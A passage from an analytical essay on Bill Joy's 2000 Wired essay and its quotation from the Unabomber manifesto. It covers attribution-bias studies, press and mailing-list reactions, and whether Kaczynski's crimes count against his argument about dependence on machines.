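Solomon Asch disputed this in *The Doctrine of Suggestion, Prestige and Imitation in Social Psychology* (1948). He gave students the same sentence, attributed to Jefferson for some and to Lenin for others, and asked them to explain what it meant. Those who thought Jefferson had written it tended to take "rebellion" as fairly mild political agitation, while those who thought it was Lenin's took it to mean revolution. Asch concluded that the two groups were judging different claims, so a difference in agreement did not show that anyone was deferring blindly to a name.

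Some phrases in the passage change meaning with their supposed author, as Asch described. A reader who thinks Kurzweil wrote that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide" will probably take it as advice to plan ahead. Coming from Kaczynski, it sounds like a reason to destroy the system before it gets that far. The scare quotes Kaczynski put around "treatment" also read differently to someone who knows that he later refused to let his lawyers present him as mentally ill.

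Yet the logic of the passage does not depend on who wrote it. The author's hopes have no bearing on whether people will delegate decisions to machines, or whether they could take them back. Asch's explanation therefore gives readers good reason to reconsider where Kaczynski's argument was heading, but much less reason to reconsider whether his forecast is right.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on a large scale in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), in which many laboratories ran the same set of studies. More than 6,000 people in 36 samples rated a sentence about preferring death to a life without freedom. Some saw it credited to George Washington and others to Osama bin Laden. Those who saw Washington's name agreed more, by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, roughly 62 percent of the Washington group agreed more strongly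 than the average member of the bin Laden group, compared with 50 percent if the name had no effect. The effect is real but modest, even with a name as widely hated as bin Laden's.

All of these studies used single sentences, which give a reader little to go on besides the name, whereas Joy quoted three paragraphs of argument. Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) is closer to Joy's case because its participants, American undergraduates, read about proposed welfare policies. Liberals and conservatives judged the policies by their content when they didn't know where the parties stood. When Cohen told them which party supported a policy, they tended to follow their own party even if the policy did not fit their ideology, and they denied that the party's position had influenced them.

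Cohen's result is probably the best support for what Kurzweil and Joy did. People pay more attention to what is in a proposal when they don't know which side it belongs to, and they are bad at noticing when a label has swayed them. Without the label, they are judging the text, though not necessarily well.

### The Gore quizzes

In the late 1990s, conservative commentators and web pages used the same device to discredit Al Gore, then the vice president. They circulated quizzes that mixed sentences from the manifesto with sentences from Gore's environmental book *Earth in the Balance* (1992) and asked readers which man had written each. Many of the sentences were hard to attribute, and the joke was that Gore thought like the Unabomber.

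The maker of a quiz like this picks the sentences from both men and can keep only those that sound alike. Gore and Kaczynski both wrote that industrial civilization was damaging nature and people's inner lives, as thousands of other authors have, but their proposals would have been very easy to tell apart. Gore called for a "Global Marshall Plan" in which rich countries would help develop and spread cleaner technologies, while Kaczynski wanted the factories destroyed.

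Kurzweil and Joy expected readers to think better of the text than its author deserved, while the quiz-makers expected them to think worse of Gore because his writing resembled the Unabomber's. The reader's experience is nearly identical in both cases, since he fails to spot the Unabomber and is embarrassed. The lesson he draws depends on what the presenter tells him next. A quiz ends with the score, whereas Joy told his readers that they should confront the argument and spent the following paragraphs doing so.

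Another difference is that a quiz's readers know from its title that some of the sentences are Kaczynski's, so they look for a fanatic. Joy's readers had no such warning, so his version is a better test of how the words strike someone who isn't looking for one.

### How much the essay needs the passage

Joy's essay is about 20 times as long as the passage, and he did not base his main argument on it. He first described the passage as an example of unintended consequences, and he gave others. Doctors and patients overused antibiotics and bred resistant bacteria, and health workers sprayed DDT against malarial mosquitoes, which became resistant too. Joy argued that such systems have many interacting parts, so a change in one place spreads in ways that are hard to predict, especially when people are involved.

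Antibiotic resistance fits the dependence argument fairly well. Each patient who takes an antibiotic has a sensible reason, as does each company that lets software make a decision, and the harm comes from the combined effect of these choices. But resistance makes the drug fail, whereas people become unable to give up Kaczynski's machines because they work.

Joy's point about unintended consequences doesn't fit the elite-control argument, because an elite that exterminates everyone else, or engineers them to be content, is acting on purpose. Joy quoted this half of the passage in full and then said almost nothing about it.

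Kaczynski worried that a tiny elite would end up controlling large systems, but Joy worried that everybody would end up with dangerous tools. In the Salon interview *Killjoy* (2000), he said that managing many companies with disastrous technology in their laboratories would be difficult, though "not inconceivable", but that letting every person in the world have it was out of the question. He concluded that people's actions, the information or the tools had to be restricted. He mentioned unpublished patents as one possibility, though he immediately compared the idea to Kafka and said it might make matters worse.

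Restrictions like these leave a small number of governments, companies and licensed scientists in charge of the most powerful technologies. Kaczynski's second scenario begins the same way, so the passage contains an objection to relinquishment that Joy never answered. He might have replied that he wanted nobody, including the elite, to have the most dangerous knowledge, but laboratory inspectors would need some of it to know what to look for.

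Joy's argument for relinquishment rests on self-replication, which Kaczynski did not mention in the passage. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), published in March when the issue had just come out, identified destructive self-replication as Joy's main concern. Reason, a libertarian magazine, remarked that Joy took the idea of dependence from the manifesto and then moved quickly to a nearer-term danger.

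In a conversation with Salon, Joy listed seven ways in which the new technologies were harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. Three of them, self-replication, commercial development and easy access to the tools, were already central to his essay. The other four were the speed of progress, the impossibility of recalling a harmful organism once released, the blurred line between machines and living things, and the difficulty of foreseeing the outcome.

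Only the last is close to what Kaczynski wrote, and Joy did not mention him in the interview. Cutting the passage and starting the essay with Moravec would make the case for relinquishment no stronger or weaker.

The quotation and its late attribution show how Joy changed his mind. He read a frightening scenario, agreed with some of it, and then found that it came from a man who had nearly killed his friend. Although this account isn't evidence about robots, it explains why he was uneasy enough to fly to Los Angeles to talk to Hillis, and it gives readers a reason to keep reading.

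### Kaczynski as the attacker Joy feared

Joy also used Kaczynski as an example of the danger. While thinking about Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Moravec, he remembered *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy added in parentheses. He did not mention Kaczynski again in the body of the essay.

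The remark matters more to the argument than the long quotation does. Joy claimed that the new technologies would bring about a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". For this to be a serious danger, there must be people who are intelligent, patient, willing to kill strangers, and able to work for years without being caught. Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for 17 years, proved that at least one existed. The kind of weapon he could build alone in a cabin was the main limit on how many people he killed.

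The danger grows with the number of people who can build a weapon of mass killing. Suppose one adult in ten million would cause a massacre if he had the means. If only 1,000 specialists can build the weapon, the chance that any of them would use it this way is about one in 10,000. If a billion people can build it, about 100 of them would. Screening and supervision might work for the specialists, but nobody can screen a billion people, which is why Joy thought the spread of the tools mattered more than the character of the companies that made them.

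The manifesto suggests that Kaczynski's hatred of modern technology would not have kept him from using genetic engineering. In paragraph 202 he wrote that revolutionaries could not hope to attack the system without using some modern technology, and his own bombs depended on the mail and on airlines. It is less clear that he would have wanted an epidemic, because he chose his victims individually, if often on thin grounds, and a plague kills people at random. But he accepted that a sudden collapse of industry would kill a great many people, so concern for bystanders might not have stopped him.

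Joy was also inconsistent about whether he feared attackers most. He told Salon in April 2000 that he was not worried about commercial companies and wanted to avoid a world in which "crazy people" had the tools. That same year, he told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that he was less concerned about a "James Bond megalomaniac" than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen disastrous outcome, because police and managers could not deal with that as readily. *How much do we need to know*, a later interview by Huang, summed up his message as keeping unprecedented power away from "malign individuals". By 2011, Joy was telling Bochannek that the essay had been about "a small number of individuals doing terrorism", and he cited the attacks of September 11, 2001, as what made people take up the story.

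The essay supports both descriptions, since Joy wrote there that a plague could come from the military, an accident or a terrorist. The passage he quoted from Kaczynski, read as a warning about unintended consequences, fits the fear of a laboratory accident or a business venture that goes wrong, while Kaczynski's bombings fit the fear of a deliberate attack. When Joy later recalled the essay, he kept the fear of attack and left out most of the fear of accidents, perhaps because September 11 had made terrorism the easier story to tell.

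A case much closer to the one Joy imagined came soon after. In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two United States senators, killing five people and sickening 17. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had done it alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence by itself could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a biologist with a grievance did use his expertise as a weapon, and he killed about as many people as Kaczynski did. The attacks did not become a catastrophe like the one in Herbert's novel because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Joy had rested his case on the danger of things that can replicate themselves in the open.

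## How the press, critics and supporters reacted in 2000 and 2001

Most critics of Joy's essay in 2000 objected to his call for relinquishment. Fewer objected to the quotation from Kaczynski, and most of those wrote on a single mailing list for enthusiasts of advanced technology. Some journalists and web writers mentioned Kaczynski only late in their pieces or not at all.

### The news reports of March 2000

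Joel Garreau broke the story in The Washington Post on Sunday, March 12, the day before the magazine went on sale and two days before the text was due online. *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000) first mentions Kaczynski in its fourth paragraph. Garreau wrote that Joy was "essentially agreeing, to his horror" with a core argument of the Unabomber, that advanced technology threatens the human species.

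Joy had conceded less, seeing only "some merit" in the reasoning of one passage. Garreau also described the argument loosely, since people die out in only some of the passage's outcomes.

Readers who saw Garreau's report first knew that the Unabomber appeared somewhere in the Wired essay, so they were less likely to take the three quoted paragraphs for Kurzweil's before Joy named their author. Garreau used Kaczynski as a hook and then moved on to self-replicating machines and plagues. Joy told him that the warning was meant to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the technology, Joy stumbled and ended with "I'm trailing off here."

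John Markoff (2000) introduced Joy in The New York Times the next day as "an unlikely prophet" and did not mention Kaczynski until about two thirds of the way through. A copy of his report that circulated online ends Joy's concession at "some merit in the reasoning", omitting "in this single passage", which makes Joy seem to agree with more of the manifesto than he did.

Markoff asked other technologists what they thought. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightens them. Hillis said that Joy had stepped back to look at the whole picture, which few technologists do. Neither mentioned Kaczynski in the remarks Markoff quoted.

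Reuters put the subheading "KACZYNSKI'S IDEAS" late in its story, and the text beneath it said only that Kaczynski shared Joy's dark vision "in part". Its reporter sought reactions at PC Forum, an industry conference in Arizona, where three people discussed technology but not Kaczynski. Michael Campbell of the software company SAP America thought people would say the world was changing dramatically for the better. Steve Kirsch, founder of the search company Infoseek, complained that some research, such as that on embryonic stem cells, was moving too slowly. Steve Larsen of Net Perceptions, another software company, said Joy was "right on the mark" about technologists who ignore long-range consequences.

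Charles Gibson opened his interview with Joy on ABC's *Good Morning America* by repeating the comparison with Einstein's letter, and he did not mention Kaczynski in his introduction.

On March 17 The Register wrote that "sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals" had pounced on the quotation, although Joy's subject was the risks of future technology. It did not name them. The most likely examples of sensationalism are Garreau's fourth paragraph and the Reuters subheading, and both are mild. Microsoft was one of Sun's fiercest rivals, but Myhrvold's remark to Markoff was about scares in general. The Register may have heard gossip that nobody printed. It called the essay "landmark" but admitted "considerable cynicism" about whether a robotic world was possible in its readers' lifetimes, so it was not defending Joy out of loyalty to his conclusions.

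### The argument on the Extropians list

Extropians hoped to use technology to overcome aging and other human limits, so Joy was proposing to give up much of what they wanted. On the night of March 13, John Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, told their mailing list that Joy had expressed sympathy for Kaczynski's ideas "if not the methods". Clark described the content as standard Luddite stuff but found it bizarre that it came from the chief scientist of Sun.

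The economist Robin Hanson (2000) also disliked the essay, calling it a sermon and comparing Joy to a grumpy grandfather who would disinherit his descendants for turning out too different from him. But he found it curious that people were shocked to agree with something Kaczynski had written. He asked, "Why must a person who does evil things be wrong about everything?" He also asked whether they would be shocked if Kaczynski had written that the sun will rise tomorrow.

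Dan Fabulich, another member, answered that the beliefs Kaczynski shared with Joy, unlike his belief in the sunrise, were an important part of why he had planted his bombs. Hal Finney (2000), a programmer, argued that if Joy was right that the current path leads to the destruction of the human race, then from Joy's point of view a bombing campaign could be completely justified, and Kaczynski's only failing was that he was ineffective. Finney wrote that "the two men are not so different, after all," and argued that Joy's plan was worse than the bombings because it called for a surveillance state larger than any in history and would cause far more deaths by derailing economic growth.

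This was the harshest version of the complaint on the list, and it has two weaknesses. First, Finney said that a few mail bombs cannot change the course of history. If so, someone who shares Joy's fears has no reason to send any, whatever he thinks about the morality. Second, the comparison rests on Joy's forecast and his remedy, so it would work just as well if Joy had never quoted Kaczynski. The quotation put the Unabomber in Finney's mind, but he objected mainly to relinquishment. He had already complained to the list that Joy ignored the dangers of universal monitoring and the poor people who would die if growth stopped.

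Fabulich's point is better, since Hanson's sunrise is too easy an example. A later reply to Hanson (April 7, 2000) made the point another way, arguing that if Joy had agreed with Kaczynski about child-rearing or some artist, he would simply have said that Kaczynski had reasonable views on the subject, whereas his wording suggested agreement with something "of a piece with Kaczynski's outlook". That is a fair reading of Joy's embarrassment. But Samuel Butler had made the dependence argument in 1863, so agreeing with it is little evidence of how close a person is to Kaczynski.

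Other members wondered why people felt obliged to condemn Kaczynski. Peter McCluskey suggested that those who hurry to say they disagree with him either cannot tell his reasonable arguments from his unreasonable ones, or lack the reputation for others to trust that they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who later became one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, replied on March 21 that saying bad things about a bad man earns social credit, while anyone who points out a redeeming quality becomes a target himself. In his view, such statements serve to display allegiance, and their truth hardly matters.

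McCluskey's theory does not fit Joy very well. Joy already had a strong reputation, yet he still wrote that he was no apologist for Kaczynski before conceding anything. Kaczynski had also wounded a friend of his, which is reason enough to condemn him without any thought of status. Under Yudkowsky's theory, a mob would have turned on Joy, but there is little sign of one outside this list.

### A line-by-line reply

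Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had followed nanotechnology since its beginnings, replied to Joy's essay paragraph by paragraph in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (Toth-Fejel, 2000). He objected to the substance of the quoted passage more thoroughly than anyone else that year. He questioned whether anybody could build machines that do "all things" better than people when nobody can define precisely what people do. He called the choice between machine control and human control a false dichotomy. He denied that dependence on machines was inevitable, and gave the Amish as his example.

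The Amish are a good counterexample. Their communities decide together which technologies to accept, which is roughly what Joy wanted humanity to do. But they live in a country that does not follow their rules, and their choice does not slow anyone else.

Toth-Fejel wrote that it scared him "that Joy accepts Kaczynski's premises". He objected most to the premise that a person is worth only as much as the work he can do. The phrase "useless burden" reminded him of the Nazi phrase "useless mouths", and he guessed that Joy was vulnerable to the premise because Joy drew his self-worth from his accomplishments. But in the passage Joy quoted, Kaczynski was predicting that the elite, or the system, would have no use for the masses, and he plainly hated that attitude. Toth-Fejel also wrote that Kaczynski had followed his premises logically "and became the Unabomber", although the passage contains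 no reasoning that leads from machines to murder.

Still, he did not think Joy should have left the passage out. He thought it needed to be "confronted and rejected for good reason", and he tried to do that himself.

In 2001 George Gilder and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy in print over the quotation, and Kurzweil replied. Gilder's Telecosm conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together.

### Critics who had other targets

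In a parenthesis in *Joy, to the World*, published in Reason, Virginia Postrel wrote that Joy had "snagged" one of his scenarios from the manifesto. She summarized the scenario as robots so good that people depend on them "and essentially bore ourselves to death". Her summary merges the manifesto's argument about dependence, which doesn't involve boredom, with its description of the well-cared-for masses under a benevolent elite.

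She objected to relinquishment, which she called "breathtakingly naive, blinkered, and totalitarian". She argued that enforcing it would mean inspecting every garage, basement and bathroom on a planet of six billion people, and pointed out that the authorities could not even find a man who was accused of bombing an abortion clinic and was hiding in the hills of North Carolina. She also said that Joy had misused Einstein, who never advised Roosevelt to renounce the bomb or end research in atomic physics.

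Postrel, a hostile critic, noticed Joy's other use of Kaczynski, which the news reports had missed. She used the bomber to illustrate Joy's fear herself, writing, "In the future, the Unabomber will be a molecular biologist." She accepted that the danger was real and thought the best protection was more knowledge, such as better immunization. She did not complain that Joy had quoted Kaczynski.

In *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (2000), James Woudhuysen, a British writer on design and forecasting, called the quotation "remarkable", acknowledged Joy's disgust at the murders, and then argued that Joy underrated the cost of development and the role of human decisions. The harsher phrase he is known for, "a friendly reference to the Unabomber", comes from a preface he added years later, when the drama series *Manhunt: Unabomber* was on Netflix. "Friendly" is unfair to Joy, who called the bombings criminally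 insane, though he certainly viewed the passage more favourably than he viewed its author.

Woudhuysen argued that people had been growing more dependent on machines since ancient times, "and a good thing too". This would answer someone who thought all dependence harmful, but the passage Joy quoted is about machines that make decisions, whereas the owner of a plow or a steam engine still makes the decisions.

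Kevin Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, also directly addressed the premises, starting with the drift into dependence. He mistakenly believed that Joy called his own concerns "New Luddite" thinking. The phrase came from the heading above the passage, and Joy rejected the label.

The same confusion appeared on Slashdot, a news site for programmers, where the essay drew 408 comments from March 21. One commenter objected to the claim that life without work would be purposeless. He said people would explore the arts and the stars, and he was surprised to read otherwise in an essay with so many references to Michelangelo. The references are Joy's and the claim is Kaczynski's, so he had apparently confused the two men. Joy was still complaining to Reiss about this problem in 2003. Another commenter correctly attributed the worry about dependence on machines, listing it as "the Unabomber's fear"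 alongside three other scenarios. He said there was little to say against such dependence, except that he hoped not everyone would choose it.

Elsewhere people were worried about freedom of research or were simply curious. Peter Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged members of Politech, a mailing list on politics and technology, to take the essay seriously because Joy was no crank. On Nettime, a list for critics of Internet culture, Cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, noted without any sign of disapproval that Joy "comments quite a bit on Ted Kaczynski". The post that introduced the essay on MetaFilter, a community weblog, did not mention Kaczynski and drew eight comments. Dixon summarized the essay at length that October, mentioning Kurzweil, gray goo and *The Terminator* but not the Unabomber.

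### What the supporters praised

Howard Gardner, the Harvard psychologist known for his theory of multiple intelligences, called Joy's piece "courageous" in the magazine Worldlink, as Woudhuysen reported that winter. He also credited Joy with humility, "that rarest of qualities in a creator". Gardner was praising the essay as a whole, and is not known to have said that it took courage to quote the Unabomber, who had maimed Joy's friend.

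Wired gave about ten pages of its July issue to responses from 85 readers. An extropian who described them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) had expected the readers to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here". To his disappointment, most of the responses were favorable, and many agreed with what he called "Joy's (and the Unabomber's) forebodings". He had no reason to exaggerate Joy's support, but Wired's editors had an interest in printing letters that took their cover story seriously.

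The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of Joy stepping up "like a responsible adult" with a moral crisis and a personal confession. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books, wished political leaders would be as moved by Joy's words as Edmund Burke had been by the painter Joshua Reynolds's farewell speech to his academy. Kurzweil told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody would halt computer technology, but he was more accommodating here. He wrote that relinquishment "at the right level" had to be part of the response, but that giving up broad areas would only drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with all the expertise. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, liked the idea of levels but distrusted any ban whose enforcers would need the banned technology themselves.

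Joy had sympathizers even among the extropians. Ken Clements (2000) expected the essay to be "a watershed event". Zero Powers (2000), who said he was as keen on far-out technology as anyone on the list, was glad to see the view aired. He understood Kurzweil to give humanity about a 50 percent chance of avoiding extinction, and he wanted more convincing before he voted to take that chance.

None of these people specifically defended the decision to quote Kaczynski. Two critics came closest: Hanson, who thought the essay was a sermon, and Toth-Fejel, who thought the passage was wrong from its first premise. This makes sense, because a supporter who wanted to promote relinquishment had nothing to gain by dwelling on the Unabomber, while a critic could say that a murderer may be right about something without helping Joy's proposal.

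None of the news reports quotes Gelernter's opinion of Joy's essay, though he had the best claim to one. In *Drawing Life*, published three years before the essay, he wrote that he would have told the newspapers not to publish the manifesto, but admitted that it was a tough call and that publication had led to Kaczynski. His view of Joy's essay can't be inferred from this, because the newspapers were deciding under a threat of further killing, and by 2000 Kaczynski was in prison and anyone could read his text.

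### How large the outrage was

There was little protest over the quotation. Apart from Gilder and Vigilante, only Toth-Fejel and a handful of extropians clearly objected to Joy's agreement with Kaczynski, and they all rejected the essay's conclusions as well. In the general press, Garreau made the connection between the two men sound closer than it was, but he was reporting a startling fact, without indignation. None of the news reports mentions a call for Joy to apologize or for Wired to withdraw the piece.

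Postrel, a critic of Joy, wrote that relinquishment "made TV bookers and newspaper editorialists sit up and take notice", because a scientist was saying that scientific research should stop. Joy's standing did not suffer. He kept his job at Sun, and in November the magazine Brill's Content put him on its list of influential people because of the essay.

Some of the anger is probably missing from the surviving record, because television and radio talk left fewer traces than mailing lists did and some of the argument was private. Max More (2000), who ran the Extropy Institute, told its members that a closed Wired email list that included Joy had begun debating the piece. He reported that the writer Charles Platt was criticizing the magazine for publishing it, and that Stewart Brand, Howard Rheingold and Paul Saffo had replied. More did not give Platt's reasons, which may have included the quotation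 or may have been the same ones that nearly every other critic gave.

The label "Luddite" stuck to Joy. Amara Angelica reported in *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (June 2001) that extropians had formed a Progress Action Coalition to fight opponents of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. They counted Joy, Greenpeace and the activist Jeremy Rifkin among those opponents.

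## Whether the author's crimes count against the argument

George Gilder and Richard Vigilante attacked the quotation more fully than anyone else. Their article, *Stop Everything ... It's Techno-Horror!*, appeared in March 2001 in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine that Gilder had bought the year before. They complained that Joy quoted Kaczynski "as if he were more than a demonic scrivener". A scrivener was a clerk who copied documents, so the phrase implies that Kaczynski had no ideas worth answering. They also wrote that Joy "adopts the Unabomber's stance toward technology", though they acknowledged at the end that he abandons the Unabomber's tactics.

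These are separate complaints, and each needs some premises to support it. The complaint that Joy took Kaczynski seriously needs something like this:

1. Kaczynski was a murderer and a fanatic.
2. Nobody should treat a murderous fanatic's writings as arguments that need an answer.
3. Joy treated three paragraphs by Kaczynski that way.
4. Joy was therefore wrong to do so.

The complaint about a shared stance needs more:

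1. Kaczynski thought that technology would ruin humanity and that people should give it up.
2. Joy thinks that some technologies may ruin humanity and that people should give those up.
3. Joy therefore holds Kaczynski's view of technology, without the violence.
4. Kaczynski's view of technology is wrong.
5. Joy's view is therefore wrong too.

The concession about tactics weakens the second argument. Kaczynski is infamous for his bombs. If he had only published the manifesto, he would have been one more critic of industrial society, like Jacques Ellul, whom writers quote without embarrassment. Without the bombs, Gilder and Vigilante have to show what is wrong with the view itself, and if they can do that, they don't need to mention the Unabomber. They could reply that the view leads to the bombs, as Hal Finney had argued on the Extropians list, but Joy held what they called the same stance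 and hurt nobody.

### Three fallacies

Critics can easily commit three errors here:

- The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from, when its origin has no bearing on its truth. Example: "People won't come to depend on machines, because it was a terrorist who said they would."
- An ad hominem attack answers an argument by attacking the person who makes it. Example: "Joy's case for relinquishment fails because Joy is a gloomy man who got rich from computers."
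- Guilt by association discredits a person or a view by a link to someone disreputable, where the link does not bear on the matter. Example: "Relinquishment is a bad idea, because Joy agrees with the Unabomber about machines."

The genetic fallacy judges a claim by its origin, which need not be a villain or even a person. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was no reason to believe or doubt the ring, since chemists could test the idea. An ad hominem attack targets whoever is making the argument, so a critic could use one against Kaczynski or Joy. Guilt by association transfers one person's reputation to another. The political philosopher Leo Strauss named a common version of it the *reductio ad Hitlerum*, and pointed out that Hitler's having shared a view does not refute it.

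Gilder and Vigilante's first complaint commits the genetic fallacy if they meant that the passage is false because a murderer wrote it. Perhaps they meant the milder point that Kaczynski did not deserve the attention. People cannot read everything, and skipping murderers' work is a sensible way to save time. But a rule for choosing what to read does not help in judging what one has already read, and Joy had read the passage before he learned who wrote it.

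Another respected thinker also took the manifesto seriously. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen quotes the conservative political scientist James Q. Wilson, who in 1998 called it "a carefully reasoned, artfully written paper". Wilson had no reason to flatter its author, since the manifesto mentions him with disapproval. Moen thought the praise was exaggerated, but he also thought it a mistake to assume that ideas are worthless because they motivate violence.

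### When a source does matter

A reader who cannot check a claim has to rely on the honesty and competence of the person making it. For example, Kaczynski, writing as FC, said in paragraph 95 that when one reads about the Indian nations of New England and the cities of Renaissance Italy, "one gets the impression" that people there had far more personal freedom than modern Americans. A reader who has not studied those societies has only Kaczynski's impression to go on, and has good reason to distrust it.

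Distrusting a witness is different from believing the opposite of what he says. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that people will become unable to turn their machines off, and then reads Kaczynski's prediction that they will. If Kaczynski would have made the prediction whether or not it was true, it isn't evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 30 percent. To justify dropping to 10 percent, Kaczynski would have to be nearly four times as likely to make the prediction if it were false as if it were true, and few witnesses are wrong that reliably.

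The source also matters when someone may have selected the evidence. In 1943 two researchers in Jena, Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger, reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other people to have smoked heavily. They worked at an anti-tobacco institute funded by Hitler's chancellery, so a reader at the time had good reason to wonder whether they had counted fairly. After British and American researchers found the same link in 1950, readers no longer needed to consider the institute's politics when judging whether smoking causes lung cancer.

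Kaczynski was certainly selective. Moen points out that he counted only the harms of technology and left out that average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, though Kaczynski did admit in his first paragraph that industry had lengthened lives in rich countries. He also judged the harms by a double standard. He conceded that disease threatened people before industry, but wrote that they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not be stoic about their problems too. Moen concludes that Kaczynski relied on an unstated and undefended ethical assumption that the benefits of technology have little or no value.

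A third reason to care about the source is that the author may have a goal he has not mentioned. In paragraphs 186 to 190, Kaczynski described how revolutionaries should present their ideology. They should argue rationally to intelligent and thoughtful people, and "facts should never intentionally be distorted", but everyone else would get a simplified version. He added that revolutionaries could blame either the public or the advertising industry for people's buying habits, since the facts were consistent with both, but that blaming the industry was better strategy. A reader who knows this should expect Kaczynski's facts to be more trustworthy than his choice of what to emphasize.

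Joy was the kind of reader Kaczynski hoped to attract. The passage may be persuasive because Kaczynski meant it to recruit people like Joy, which is a better argument for Gilder and Vigilante than the one about a demonic scrivener. But Kaczynski did not hide his aim. He called for a revolution in the manifesto's fourth paragraph, and Joy's quotation lacks that call only because Kurzweil's excerpt left it out. Knowing Kaczynski's aim is also more useful for deciding what to do about the forecast than for judging whether it is right.

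For some arguments, at the other extreme, the source does not matter at all. In 1964, as a graduate student, Kaczynski published a short proof of Wedderburn's theorem in The American Mathematical Monthly. According to the theorem, the order of multiplication makes no difference in any finite number system that allows division. Any mathematician can check the proof line by line, and nothing Kaczynski did afterwards affects whether it is correct.

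### The passage without its author

The passage on intelligent machines is somewhere between a proof and testimony. Readers can examine its steps, but the steps are predictions, and readers have to judge how likely they are.

Most of the dependence argument's premises can be checked without trusting Kaczynski. Anyone can observe whether companies hand decisions to software, whether the people who used to make those decisions keep their skills, and who owns the large computer systems. Samuel Butler and Norbert Wiener had already made similar arguments, so a reader could have met this one without hearing of the Unabomber. Kaczynski often ignores the benefits of technology, but that weakens the dependence argument less than the rest of the manifesto, because the dependence argument assumes those benefits.

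Kaczynski selectively left out possibilities such as arrangements in which people and machines share control. Knowing who wrote the passage helps here, because it warns the reader that he wanted every possibility to lead to the same conclusion. Moen notes that Kaczynski predicted extermination or a comfortable captivity without arguing that these were the only outcomes, although he also held that no society can predict its own behavior over any considerable span of time. But a reader who had never heard of Kaczynski could find this gap in the text.

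Kaczynski's life bears directly on one premise, that people who have everything provided for them will find their lives purposeless. He based it on his theory of the power process, and there is reason to suspect that he drew some of that theory from his own experience, since he had given up an academic career for a cabin. A man who finds nearly every modern occupation empty may be mistaken about how other people feel. Pointing this out is not a fallacy, because the premise is partly a report of his own experience. It can still be checked against other people's experience, for example by asking retired people whether their gardens and choirs are enough for them.

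States have exterminated populations they considered useless, so the premise about a ruthless elite has support that doesn't depend on Kaczynski. That remains true even if he expected others to kill strangers because he had done so himself.

Joy never asked readers to believe the passage on Kaczynski's authority. He named Kaczynski after quoting it, when the name could only make the argument less attractive. Gilder and Vigilante's first complaint would apply to someone who cited Kaczynski as an expert on society, not to Joy.

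### Whether Joy shared Kaczynski's stance

A "stance toward technology" could mean a set of fears, a judgment of what technology has done so far, or a plan. The table compares what Kaczynski wrote as FC with Joy's and Kurzweil's positions.

| | Kaczynski | Joy | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Industrial Revolution | "A disaster for the human race" | It "immeasurably improved everyone's life" | It did real damage, but there is no going back |
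| What people should give up | All technology that depends on large organizations | Certain kinds of knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and weapons of mass destruction | Narrow, especially dangerous capabilities, and no broad fields |
| By what means | Revolution in all countries, violent or not | Treaties, inspections, a code of ethics and whistleblowers | Professional guidelines, regulation and defensive technology |
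| Whether good and bad technology can be separated | No | Yes, with difficulty | Not by giving up whole fields |

Joy and Kaczynski disagree about medical progress, and both wrote about diabetes. Joy wrote that his grandfather, who had the disease, benefited greatly from the treatments that became available in his lifetime. Kaczynski used a cure for diabetes to argue that medical progress also brings evils. He argued that people with a genetic tendency to the disease would survive and have children as often as anyone else, the genes would spread, and the only remedy would be a eugenics program or large-scale genetic engineering.

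Joy and Kaczynski also disagree about ethical codes. Joy wanted scientists to adopt one, but Kaczynski had argued in paragraph 124 of the manifesto that a code of medical ethics would make matters worse, because somebody, probably the upper middle class, would be imposing its values on everyone else's genes. He thought a code would protect freedom only if it prohibited all genetic engineering of human beings, and he was sure that no technological society would ever apply such a code.

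Kaczynski considered Joy's kind of proposal and dismissed it. In paragraph 112 he complained about people who want to keep the benefits of technology and "suggest naive schemes" for reconciling it with freedom. In paragraph 141 he wrote that overthrowing the technological system would be much easier than putting effective, permanent restraints on any one part of it, such as genetic engineering. He reasoned that few people will devote their lives to imposing a restraint, while a revolution can inspire great sacrifices.

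Gilder and Vigilante have a stronger case if "stance" means what Joy and Kaczynski feared. Like Kaczynski, Joy thought no one was steering technology's advance. He quoted Thoreau's line that "we do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us", wrote that people must find outlets for their creativity "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth", and doubted that material progress makes people happy. Kaczynski would have agreed with all of this. But Joy took the point about happiness from the Dalai Lama, whose *Ethics for the New Millennium* he recommended, and the warning about technology taking on a life of its own from the history of the atomic bomb. One could just as fairly say that Joy adopted the Dalai Lama's stance, because many people share these opinions and the accuser chooses which of them to mention.

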